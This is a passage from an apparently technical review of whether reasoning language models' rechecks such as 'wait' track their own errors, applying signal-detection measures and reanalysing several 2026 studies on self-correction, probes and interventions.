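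Fleming and Lau warn that type-2 judgements are especially prone to this problem. If the evidence behind people's answers follows bell curves of equal width, the evidence for their right and wrong answers generally doesn't follow such curves. In Kou and colleagues' test, the experimenters decided which copies contained an error. This makes the test more like a type-1 task, and so less prone to the problem.

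Language models do show unequal widths. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, used the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the signal and found that in some conditions one curve was nearly twice as wide as the other. A later reanalysis with better grading and different bins found a difference of about 30% or less, so the example above is probably somewhat extreme.

A safer measure uses many thresholds instead of one. The researcher plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each threshold, which gives the type-2 ROC curve. The area under this curve is 0.5 if the signal is useless and 1 if it separates wrong states from right ones perfectly. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong state has a stronger signal than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half.

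A single "wait" gives only one point on this curve, but a state's chance of a recheck, estimated from repeated continuations, can serve as a graded signal. Suppose three wrong states have recheck chances of 50%, 30% and 10%, and three right states have 20%, 10% and 5%. The wrong state has the higher chance in seven of the nine pairs and ties in one. Counting the tie as half, the area under the curve is 7.5/9, or 0.83. For comparison, model A's d′ of 1.06 corresponds to an area of about 0.77 if the bell curves are equally wide.

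Psychologists can also trace the curve by changing the payoffs, which moves people's criterion without changing what they perceive. Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its tokens, isn't a clean equivalent because it also changes the answers the model is judging. Cacioli found that raising it moved the criterion but also increased the area under the curve, while one model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

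Warning a model against one kind of mistake seems to work better. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) warned GPT-5 and two other models this way. The criterion moved in the expected direction in most comparisons, but GPT-5's d′ also changed by as much as 41% between instructions.

### Holding the question fixed

None of these measures helps if hard questions cause both errors and rechecks. The invented model that responded only to difficulty has a d′ of zero on hard problems and zero on easy ones, but about 0.49 when the two are pooled. Fleming and Lau assume that the experimenter keeps difficulty roughly constant, so that variation in accuracy and confidence comes from inside the observer.

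The best way to measure whether a model's rechecks track its errors is to compare its different attempts at the same question. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four models solve each maths problem eight times and state their confidence after every step. Theron analysed only the problems that a model solved between 15% and 85% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each trace without seeing the confidence ratings. It agreed with a human about the exact step in 28 of the 30 traces checked.

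Theron compared the change in confidence at the first error with the change at the same step in error-free attempts at the same problem. Confidence fell by at most 1.2 percentage points more at the error. Later steps have also had more chances to go wrong. Among steps at the same position, the area under the curve was between 0.500 and 0.561, at or barely above chance.

These models had no special training in long reasoning, and stating a number is different from rechecking, so the result is weak evidence about rechecks. The same design would work well for rechecks, but it leaves few problems to analyse when the model is strong. Phi-4, the strongest of the four models, solved so many of its 400 problems reliably that only 25 were left. A test of a current frontier model would need much harder questions.

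Traces from the same problem also resemble each other, so they aren't independent evidence. For one of Theron's models, the extra fall in confidence was statistically significant when each trace was counted separately (p = 0.01) but not after traces were averaged within each problem (p = 0.06).

Pooling can greatly change published results. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) trained small models with reinforcement learning and gave them maths problems, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. GPT-4o flagged traces in which a model changed its approach midway. For the smallest model, 2.6% of traces with a change reached the right answer, compared with 16.4% of the others.

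Much of that gap comes from mixing the three tasks. About five in six of the model's shifts occurred in Rush Hour puzzles, which it almost never solved. In maths alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without, a gap of 18 points. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro controlled for the problem and the temperature, the gap shrank to about 8 points.

### Why useful rechecks appear in worse traces

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro call the shifts "generally harmful to accuracy". But if a model changes course when its work is going wrong, traces with a change of course *should* be less accurate, just as people who have recently seen a doctor are less healthy on average than people who haven't.

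Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at one problem, and 40 of them are wrong at the halfway point. The model rechecks 24 of the wrong attempts and 12 of the right ones. The rechecks fix 30% of those wrong attempts and spoil 1% of those right ones, and attempts without a recheck don't change. Of the 36 attempts with a recheck, about 19 end up right, or 53%. Of the 64 without one, 48 end up right, or 75%. The attempts with a recheck are 22 points less accurate, even though the rechecks raised overall accuracy from 60% to 67%.

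An 8-point gap on the same problem could therefore appear whether the shifts help, hurt or do nothing. To tell these apart, a researcher has to control when the model reconsiders. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also did this, by having the same model answer every question again with an added cue to reconsider. Its accuracy in maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, and about twice as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. So reconsidering can help these models, but this doesn't show that the shifts they made on their own helped.

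### Scoring the work before the recheck

The final answer is a bad guide to whether the work was wrong when the model rechecked it. A successful recheck corrects the error, so scoring by the final answer counts that hit as a false alarm. In the same example, the model's true hit rate is 60% and its false-alarm rate is 20%, which gives a d′ of 1.09, but scoring by final answers gives only 0.60. If the rechecks repaired every error, almost all of them would appear to be rechecks of correct work.

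Judging rechecks by the final answer can also count a false alarm as a hit. When Theron inserted a confidence rating of 10% after correct steps, the share of problems solved fell by up to 22.8 points. If a recheck spoils correct work in this way, the final answer is wrong, and the recheck appears to have responded to an error that did not exist when it began.

The model's reasoning has to be scored for correctness using only the text before the recheck. One method is to cut the trace just before "wait" and make the model answer at once. This works well if the model has already reached a result. In the middle of a long derivation, the forced answer may be wrong only because the model hasn't finished, even if every line so far is correct.

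Repeated continuation avoids this problem. The researcher lets the model continue many times from the same prefix (the text up to the cut) and records how often it ends up wrong. This takes much more computation, and the continuations may also contain rechecks, so an error that the model nearly always repairs will look harmless. Blocking recheck words in the continuations reduces this effect but may also change the rest of the solution. Whichever method the researcher chooses, they also need to apply it to points where the model did not recheck, since the misses and correct passes come from those points.

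The original trace's outcome isn't enough to tell whether a recheck tracks an error. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with inserted doubts, some failed solutions that were cut early recovered even without an inserted doubt. Those solutions may have gone wrong only after the cut, or contained a mistake before it that could still be fixed.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers planted errors in the reasoning of R1 models on grade-school maths. In 55% to 78% of cases, the models gave the right final answer but left the error uncorrected in the trace. They wrote an explicit correction in fewer than 6%. Judged by the text, most of these cases are misses, although the right final answers suggest that the models somehow worked around the errors. A miss in the table therefore doesn't prove that the error had no effect inside the model.

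Automatic labels can also reverse a result. Kou and colleagues had people label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 as revisions or not, and the share of revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% over reinforcement learning. When a language model labelled the same sentences, the share fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. A second model's labels were close to the human ones. Automatic marking of answers as right or wrong is no more reliable. Cacioli (2026) published two versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* before discovering that the automatic marker had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's, mostly because it missed right answers inside longer sentences. With better marking, a perfect inverse relation between models' accuracy and how informative their confidence was weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

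### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

The area under the type-2 curve avoids most problems with the criterion, but it still depends on how good the subject is at the task. Someone who guesses at random on a two-choice test is right half the time by luck, and could not tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones even with perfect self-knowledge. A better performer has more evidence, both for answering and for judging the answer.

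Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′. They first calculate an ordinary d′ for the task itself, such as how well someone distinguishes two tones. They then look at the person's confidence ratings and work out what d′ an ideal observer, who used all the available evidence to judge confidence, would need in order to produce those ratings. That value is meta-d′, and

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

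An M-ratio of 1 means that a person's confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind their answers. An M-ratio of 0.7 means that the ratings reflect only 70% of it.

Servajean and Servajean made the case for using the M-ratio in AI research in March 2026. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three two-choice tasks: telling positive from negative sentences, spoken from written ones, and spotting whether someone had deleted a "the". After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. The area under the curve mostly followed how well the models did the tasks; its rank correlation with d′ was 0.9. In one comparison, the two measures gave opposite rankings, with Mistral's model having a higher M-ratio but a smaller area under the curve on spoken and written sentences than DeepSeek's had on positive and negative ones.

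This is a good argument for two-choice tasks, but most maths problems and factual questions are open-ended, and Cacioli showed why the M-ratio fails there. Open-ended questions don't offer the two fixed options needed to calculate the ordinary d′. A researcher can force the calculation by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two stimuli and confidence as the response. But then d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of correctness and confidence, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction. The remaining variation reflects the unequal widths of the bell curves. In Cacioli's data, ranking the models and conditions by M-ratio gave almost the same order as ranking them by those widths, with a correlation of 0.95.

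An earlier version of Cacioli's paper used the M-ratio this way. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, also calculate both quantities from correctness and confidence, partly on open-ended maths problems. They report M-ratios from 0.62 to 0.92 and conclude that models' self-assessment is better on a confidence scale of 0–20 than on one of 0–100. If Cacioli is right, some of the differences in M-ratio may come from how the confidence ratings are distributed and which cut-offs are chosen, since a new scale would change these too.

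Cacioli's replacement is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence signal removes:

meta-I₂ᵣ = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right, and I is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. With rechecks as the signal, model A scores about 0.10 and model B scores 0. The measure works for any kind of question, but it corrects only for how often the model is right, not for how much evidence it had. In Cacioli's data, it ranked the four models in the same order as the area under the curve did.

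An efficiency measure for rechecks is mainly useful for comparing models. To tell whether a model monitors itself at all, one can use a regression to test directly whether its rechecks still track errors when the public cues are equal.

### A regression for rechecks

Let p be the chance that the model rechecks in a given state. The regression is

log [p / (1 − p)] = a_q + b × E + g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + …

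Here a_q is a separate baseline for each question, which accounts for its difficulty. E is 1 if the work is wrong and 0 if it is right. Alternatively, E can be the share of repeated continuations that end up wrong. The x terms are predictors that anyone could calculate from the text, such as an outside reader's estimate that the work is wrong, the position in the trace and the number of recent rechecks.

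The coefficient b measures how an error changes the odds of a recheck when everything else in the regression is equal. If b is 0.7, an error doubles those odds, which would raise a 20% chance of a recheck to 33%. For the invented model that responds only to difficulty, leaving difficulty out of the regression makes an error appear to multiply the odds by 2.2. Including difficulty brings the multiplier to exactly 1, so b is zero.

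d'Aliberti and Ribeiro fitted a regression of this general form, with a baseline for each problem, to see whether shifts go with uncertainty. Their predictor was how widely the model had spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. A one-standard-deviation increase roughly doubled the odds of a shift in crosswords but cut them by about 40% in maths. However, they averaged this spread over the whole trace, including everything the model wrote after the shift. To explain a recheck, every predictor has to come from before it.

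The outside reader is the hardest part to get right. If the reader misses errors that are plain in the text, b will be positive even for a model that is only proofreading. Random noise in the reader's estimates has a similar effect. A stronger reader reduces this problem, but a perfect one would leave no difference for E to explain. The researcher should repeat the analysis with several readers of increasing strength. If b shrinks towards zero while its margin of error stays small, the model was probably responding to the text. If b stays the same and only the margin of error grows, the stronger readers rarely give correct and incorrect work the same rating, which leaves too few states to compare.

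## Do rechecks in current models follow errors?

Kou and colleagues planted arithmetic errors in partial solutions, so they knew exactly where each error was. Models' own mistakes are harder to study because nobody knows in advance where they are. Most researchers have therefore collected finished traces, found the rechecks and asked what each one achieved. They typically find that about nine in ten achieved nothing. A model that is usually right would produce the same figure even if it caught most of its errors, so the figure is not strong evidence of habit.

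The most recent model in these studies is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025. All the models except DeepSeek-R1, its update R1-0528 and GPT-4o have open weights and 32 billion parameters or fewer. Nearly all the problems come from mathematics. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such problems, so their rates could be quite different.

### Most rechecks change nothing

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. A language model marked every line in a trace that gave an answer to the question, right or wrong. Everything between one answer and the next counted as a "reflection". People who checked 100 traces accepted 94% of the marked answers.

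Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The unchanged answers include wrong ones that the model repeated.

Kang and colleagues also report how often the first and the final answers were right, which is more informative. These are the figures for Qwen3-8B, with a last column that follows from the other two:

| Problem set | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers repaired (net) |
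|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% |

"Net" means repairs minus right answers that the model spoiled. On MATH-500, which is much easier than the AIME, Qwen3-8B gave an average of 6.94 answers per trace, or about 594 reflections per 100 traces. Only about eight of those 100 traces had a wrong first answer, and the model repaired about five of them. A model can therefore fix about two-thirds of its wrong first answers even when more than 99% of its reflections fix nothing.

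The two-thirds figure is probably too high. The marking model was mistaken about roughly 6% of the answers it marked, and only 7.8% of first answers on MATH-500 were wrong, so some of the "wrong first answers" may have been intermediate results. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B had far more errors to repair and repaired almost none.

That doesn't show that the model failed to detect those errors. It may have rechecked a wrong answer but checked the wrong part of its reasoning and kept the answer, which would be a hit for monitoring but a failure of control. Calculating a hit rate and a false-alarm rate from these traces would require counting how often the model kept checking after a wrong answer and how often it did so after a right one.

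*Self-Verification Dilemma* also covers rechecks made before the first answer. GPT-5 labelled each step in traces from four models and often classed about a third or more as reflective. It then separated rechecks of earlier results from changes of strategy. A person who labelled 1,000 reflective steps agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% and found 54 rechecks that corrected something and 428 that didn't.

So the labels are fairly reliable, but the 85–95% of rechecks that "only confirm" also include those that missed a real error or introduced a new one. GPT-5 was instructed to label these unsuccessful, along with rechecks of results that were already right.

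The answer may also depend on which rechecks are collected. For another part of the same study, the researchers collected 10,000 rechecks from older contest problems. GPT-5 judged about 30% of them necessary because they had found or corrected an error, at least twice the share in the main analysis.

### Does training improve correction?

Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 percentage points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution of later reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Reinforcement learning seems to have made these models better at solving problems without making them much better at repairing their answers. However, a recheck in the middle of a derivation can improve the first answer, and this method would count that improvement as better solving.

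They also tried to teach correction directly by fine-tuning two models on traces for about 6,000 problems, varying the share of traces in which a wrong answer became right from 0% to 100%. Afterwards, the chance that a wrong answer would be followed by a right one stayed between about 4% and 6%, with no upward trend as the share of corrected traces increased.

Kou and colleagues found a clearer benefit from reinforcement learning, which made OLMo-3 more sensitive to planted errors. The two results are compatible because they measured whether the model reacted to an error, and a model can get better at that without getting better at finding the right answer afterwards.

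### Do harder problems bring more rechecks?

If rechecks follow likely errors, models should recheck more on harder problems. *Self-Verification Dilemma* found that all four models it tested had their highest share of reflective steps on MATH-500, which is easier than the AIME, and concluded that reflection does not reliably track difficulty. But Kim and colleagues found that models trained on R1's traces wrote "wait" and similar words more often on the AIME than on MATH-500, and concluded that these words reflect the model's uncertainty.

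One group measured a share of the trace and the other a count per solution, and data from Kang and colleagues show how much this difference matters. After its first answer, Qwen3-8B wrote another 2,345 tokens on MATH-500 and 3,676 on AIME 2024, so it did more checking on the harder problems. But it also needed more tokens to reach a first answer on AIME, 10,723 compared with 2,522 on MATH-500. The text after the first answer therefore made up 48% of the MATH-500 traces and 26% of the AIME traces.

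Counting answers doesn't show whether rechecks follow errors either. Qwen3-8B gave more answers per trace on MATH-500 than on AIME 2024 (6.9 vs. 4.3), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces gave fewer (2.5 vs. 3.5), and gpt-oss-20b gave about the same number on both (3.0 vs. 3.2).

Hard problems need longer solutions, which take longer to check, so even a purely habitual checker would write more when checking them. Comparisons between models have the same weakness. On AIME 2024, Kim and colleagues found 75% more uses of "wait" in a 1.5-billion-parameter model than in a 14-billion-parameter one. The smaller model makes more errors, but it also writes longer solutions.

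### Doubts without a visible error

Kim and colleagues address the question of private signals most directly. They had GPT-5 classify what came just before the correction in traces where a model followed a wrong path, corrected itself and reached the right answer. In four reasoning models, 65% to 78% of corrections followed an explicit sign of trouble in the text, such as a negative angle or a contradiction. In the rest, the model wrote something like "let me double-check" without any such sign and then found the mistake.

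Most successful corrections in these models therefore began with a public cue. The others may reflect self-monitoring, but they come only from traces in which the model made an error and then corrected it, so they can't be used to estimate how often a model rechecks correct work.

The researchers sampled 80 traces per model that contained a doubt but no visible error. GPT-5 received the right answer and the text up to the doubt, and judged whether the model was on a wrong path. The average precision of 24.4% comes from this test. With so few traces, each model's figure has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 11 percentage points, so the ranking of the four models is uncertain.

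The average is also compatible with almost any degree to which doubts track errors, because it doesn't show how often the models were on a wrong path. If they were on one 5% of the time, these doubts were about six times as likely on a wrong path as on a right one, but if it was 40% of the time, they were only half as likely. Having GPT-5 judge randomly chosen points in the same traces would be an easy way to estimate this rate.

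Even a good result would not show what caused the doubts. GPT-5 looked for an explicit sign of an error that the model had encountered, such as an impossible value. A wrong line several steps earlier would not count, although a careful reader could find it. Some of the doubts "without a visible error" may therefore come from ordinary proofreading.

### A closer look at *The Illusion of Insight*

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro draw the most negative conclusion of any of these studies, that changes of approach are symptoms of unstable inference and not a mechanism for self-correction. They counted a "shift" only if a trace contained a cue such as "wait" and then materially changed its plan. A recheck that confirms earlier work is not a shift, which is one reason they found shifts in only 6.31% of traces across all their trained models and tasks.

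People found the category hard to apply. Pairs of human annotators agreed only 70% of the time, though GPT-4o's labels matched the majority view on 18 of 20 test traces.

For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a breakdown by task shows how much of the gap in accuracy comes from pooling:

| Task | Traces | With a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 320,000 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
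| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Sliding-block puzzles | 320,000 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Together | 723,200 | 7.6% | 2.6% | 16.4% |

If traces with a shift had been exactly as accurate as the others within each task, the pooled accuracies would still have been about 5% with a shift and 16% without, so roughly four-fifths of the 14-point gap would remain. Excluding the puzzles, accuracy is 15% with a shift and 28% without, which makes traces without a shift about twice as accurate instead of six times.

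In crosswords, traces with a shift were more accurate. With the clue held fixed, this advantage shrank to about 3 points and could easily be due to chance. At the highest temperature, traces with a shift were less accurate by about the same amount.

The mathematics result is more solid. With the problem held fixed, a shift went with a loss of 5 to 8 percentage points in all three models that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro trained on mathematics. Since useful shifts could produce such a loss too, it is more informative to turn the mathematics figures around and ask how often shifts occurred in traces that ended wrong or right:

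| Model | Shifts in traces that ended wrong | Shifts in traces that ended right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 6.6% | 3.2% |

Shifts were two to five times as common in traces with wrong final answers as in traces with correct ones. The shift rates in these two groups are only rough substitutes for hit and false-alarm rates, because they use the final answer instead of the work before the shift, and they mix easy problems with hard ones. If they were true hit and false-alarm rates, they would suggest that shifts do follow errors, though the models miss nearly all errors.

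Problem difficulty probably explains much of the difference in accuracy between traces with and without a shift. At the highest temperature, Qwen2.5-7B was right in 35% of traces with a shift and 65% of those without. When the researchers had it answer again, it was right 45% of the time if its first attempt had contained a shift and still 65% if it had not. Most of the gap therefore remained on the second attempt, as it would if shifts mainly marked hard problems. However, the second attempts covered only about half of the traces.

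The set-up may have added to the penalty. The mathematics instructions limited responses to 750 tokens, so a model that abandoned its plan halfway had little room to finish a new one. DeepSeek-R1 got only about 53% of MATH-500 right in this study. The later R1-0528 scored 98.4% in the tests by Kang and colleagues, using an average of 2,241 tokens to reach its first answer. The instructions also encouraged models to reconsider, and those for crosswords supplied the exact sentence with which to start.

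d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also searched for true "aha moments". These were problems that earlier versions of a model had almost always failed, with few shifts, and on which attempts with a shift now did better than average. They found very few, and even some of those are doubtful. With eight attempts per problem, one lucky attempt is enough. In one of their examples, a single attempt contained a shift and the study's records credit it with the only right answer. Yet the answer printed for it is −1/27, while the question asks for a sum of absolute values, which can't be negative.

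The relation between shifts and entropy, the spread of next-token probabilities, is mixed. Shifts were slightly more common in high-entropy traces on the puzzles, as they were on crosswords, but the relation across all tasks was slightly negative, which could be chance. Averaging entropy over the whole trace could hide a brief moment of uncertainty just before a shift, so this is weak evidence against an internal trigger.

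In mathematics, shifts also went with a smaller loss of accuracy when entropy was high: 7 points in the most uncertain fifth of traces, compared with 23 in the others. But the model had less accuracy to lose in the uncertain traces, where it was right only about 20% of the time, compared with 36% in the rest. The smaller loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean that shifts were more useful there.

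### Making a model reconsider

The cue that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro added for the second attempt was "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." In mathematics, it raised the smallest model's accuracy by 8.41 points. Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.97 points on a smaller sample, but Llama 3.1-8B lost 4.19. Their counts of changed answers show why:

| Model | Wrong at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
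|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% | 23% | 23% | +8.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 34% | 17% | +6.0 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 56% | 22% | 37% | −4.2 points |

The smallest model was as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as to correct a wrong one. Its accuracy rose only because most of its initial answers were wrong. Llama was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. At those rates, the cue would have helped only if more than 63% of Llama's initial answers had been wrong.

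The researchers compared the cued second attempt only with the first attempt, and these results would be easier to interpret if they had also tested a second attempt without the cue. Luck can't explain the smallest model's gain. Its answers changed from wrong to right twice as often as from right to wrong, whereas two independent attempts of equal quality would produce about as many changes in each direction.

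Still, the second attempt may have been better for reasons unrelated to doubt. The prompt "Let's think step by step" is known to improve models' answers even on a first attempt. If the model could still see its earlier solution, it also had more tokens to continue working on it. Replacing the cue with a neutral sentence would test both possibilities.

Kim and colleagues inserted doubts into failed solutions, and they did include a control with nothing inserted. Late in a solution, the doubt itself helped, and "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right" worked about as well as an explicit promise to double-check. But all of those solutions were wrong, and the spoiled answers in the table above suggest that the same sentence could spoil many correct ones.

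A model with a good error signal could avoid that damage by reconsidering only when it is likely to be wrong. Results conflict on whether entropy could serve as this signal. In mathematics, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found that the cue helped the smallest model by 15 points in the most uncertain fifth of cases and by 6 in the others. But the uncertain cases also had more wrong answers to repair. Once they controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, entropy hardly predicted success on the second attempt. In a smaller experiment with three other cues, the relation was strong under similar controls.

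### Taking rechecks away

Removing rechecks lowered accuracy in two studies, which suggests that at least some rechecks are useful. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, a small classifier detected the start of a recheck, and a program inserted a sentence stating that the result needed no further checking. Doing this for every detected recheck shortened traces by 11–13% and lowered average accuracy by 1.4–2.5 points in three models. Kang and colleagues ended Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first answer, which reduced token use by 30% and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

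Kim and colleagues found a larger loss, around 10%, when they blocked nine doubt words, but they removed more than rechecks. Their list includes "maybe", "perhaps" and "might", which models also use to propose ideas. The models sometimes wrote "hold on" or "let me verify" instead, so they could still check without the blocked words, as Yu and colleagues had also found.

Rechecks therefore seem to add a few points of accuracy. But that doesn't show that they follow errors, because a model that rechecked at random would also lose accuracy without its rechecks. A better test would remove only some of the rechecks and compare the result with removing the same number at random.

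*Self-Verification Dilemma* includes half of this test. For each new recheck, a program searched the collection of 10,000 earlier rechecks for the 30 with the most similar preceding text, and blocked the new one only if more than 80% of those 30 had been unnecessary. This kept about 70–75% of the savings in length, while average accuracy rose by about half a point in two models and fell by 0.9 points in the third. Without a comparison to random removal, we can't be sure that the selection explains these results, but it probably contributed.

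Kang and colleagues had some success with even less information. A small model read only the question and decided whether to let Qwen3-8B continue to a third answer. This reduced the loss from stopping early from 3.8 to 2.9 points, though it also saved fewer tokens.

Both programs used only public cues. The reasoning models had the same text and still began many rechecks that a simple search could identify as probably pointless. This is consistent with habit, but also with a training reward that never penalised unnecessary rechecks.

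## Do internal signs of doubt precede rechecks?

A recheck that looks pointless in the text may still have followed doubt inside the model, such as a near tie between two answers that the trace doesn't show. Researchers who have the model's weights can look for that doubt by estimating how confident the model is at each point in a trace and comparing those estimates with where it rechecks.

### Two running estimates of confidence

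The simpler estimate comes from forcing the model to answer early. A researcher cuts the trace at some point, adds the marker that ends the reasoning and the first words of an answer, and records the probability the model assigns to each possible completion. On a question with options A to D, the model might give B 40% after ten sentences and 95% after twenty. The method is slightly artificial because a model forced to answer may settle on an option it would otherwise have kept checking.

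A probe estimates the same thing without interrupting the model. At every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers record these over many traces and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict each trace's final answer from them. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that a probe reading one token at a time predicted R1's final answer only 32% of the time on four-option questions, while a probe that could combine all the tokens so far averaged 88%. The second kind of probe scored 28%, about chance, when trained on random answers, so it was probably detecting the model's answer rather than solving the question itself.

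Both methods measure confidence in the answer the model is going to give, which is different from the chance that its work is right. A model that is certain of a wrong answer will look confident by either method.

Some probes predict errors instead. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that separated a small model's wrong solutions from its right ones with an area under the curve of 0.95. The model's own confidence ratings hardly differed, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. Much of the probe's success may have come from detecting hard problems, so the researchers also compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The probe's scores still differed clearly in three of four ordinary models. In the one reasoning model, which DeepSeek trained on R1's traces, wrong solutions scored slightly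 *lower* than right ones, but this could easily be chance because only 14 problems were usable.

Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted errors in chains of arithmetic. Their probes distinguished corrupted chains from clean ones almost perfectly (above 0.98) but were near chance at predicting which corrupted chains would end in a wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their error signal to improve a model's answers, including prompting the model to revise when the signal was high, and none helped much.

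In at least one setting, a model uses an internal sign of doubt to detect its errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then judge its own answers. It rejected 32% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. Activations at the line break after an answer predicted which wrong answers it would reject (0.96) far better than its stated confidence and token probabilities did together (0.72). When the researchers corrupted the model's information about its answer, restoring the activations at that line break brought back its ability to detect errors. But the researchers asked for every check, and they only suggest that reasoning models might use the same signal to start rechecks.

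### *Reasoning Theater*

Boppana and colleagues studied checks that models start on their own. They tested R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux contains exam questions that mostly need recall, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. At each step of a trace, they compared a probe, a forced answer and the judgement of a third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read only the text.

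On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start, long before it could be predicted from the text. In one trace about the term "New World Order", the probe assigned over 90% probability to one option before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On GPQA, the three estimates rose more closely together, especially for R1.

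The probe's early lead on MMLU doesn't establish a private signal in the sense needed here, because Gemini had instructions not to solve the question itself. A capable reader free to solve it could often have guessed both the answer and that R1 would be sure of it.

Gemini also marked every point where a model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered earlier reasoning. Boppana and colleagues then separated the MMLU traces in which the probe began at 90% confidence or more and never fell below it:

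| Model | Constantly confident traces | Turns per step in those traces | Turns per step in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 215 of 522 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 124 of 514 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

The rates in the table differ only by a factor of about two, although according to the abstract such turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. R1's overall rate of 0.038 turns per step implies that the constantly confident traces, where the probe never registered much doubt, contained roughly 28% of all its steps and 15% of all its turns. The remaining traces need not contain large shifts either, because they would include a trace in which the probe stayed at 85% throughout.

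Question difficulty could explain the whole difference, since the question is usually easy when a probe starts at 90% and stays there. Separating difficulty from doubt would require several traces per question, some confident and some not, but the test set had only about one trace per question.

The comparison also leaves out many of the rechecks most likely to be habitual. Gemini was told to be conservative and mark only genuine changes of course, so it would often not mark a routine "let me double-check" that confirms a result.

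If doubt triggers these turns, it should come before them. Boppana and colleagues looked for moments when the probability of the leading answer changed by at least 20 points between two steps, and checked whether a turn followed within ten steps. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after such a shift as in stretches without one, and gpt-oss-120b reconsidered 59% of the time after a shift, compared with 35% without one. On GPQA, R1 showed no such pattern, and gpt-oss-120b reconsidered less often after a shift. The results changed substantially with the size of the shift and the number of steps used, and Boppana and colleagues concluded that shifts and turns had no consistent local relationship.

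This is weaker evidence against a link than it seems. The probes were trained on MMLU and were much less accurate on GPQA, averaging 68% for R1 and 51% for gpt-oss-120b, so they would have missed or falsely detected many shifts there. A shift is also a poor measure of doubt. A model stuck at 50% confidence in each of two answers has good reason to recheck but shows no shift. A jump from 60% to 95% is a large shift, but it removes a reason to recheck.

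### The moment before a recheck

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) instead measured the level of confidence at the points where a model has just stated an answer and either stops or continues. It used three 32-billion-parameter models. In 84% to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer about five to nine times on average. At least half of the proposals before the last one were immediately followed by "wait", "but" or a similar word.

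At each proposal, the model was asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. The ratings correlated only weakly with whether it stopped. The correlation was 0.15 overall and 0.22 within a single trace, where the highest possible values were just under 0.6.

An internal measure of confidence correlated with stopping more strongly than the ratings did. Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average activations at low ratings from those at high ratings to get a direction of increasing confidence, then measured how far along it the activations lay at each proposal. In Olmo 3 and Qwen3, both trained with reinforcement learning, this measure correlated with stopping at 0.49 and 0.64, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for the ratings on the same proposals. In traces that ended wrong, the ratings were almost unrelated to stopping, but the internal measure still correlated with it at 0.36 and 0.58. These are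 the best results so far for a signal inside the model that precedes its decision to continue.

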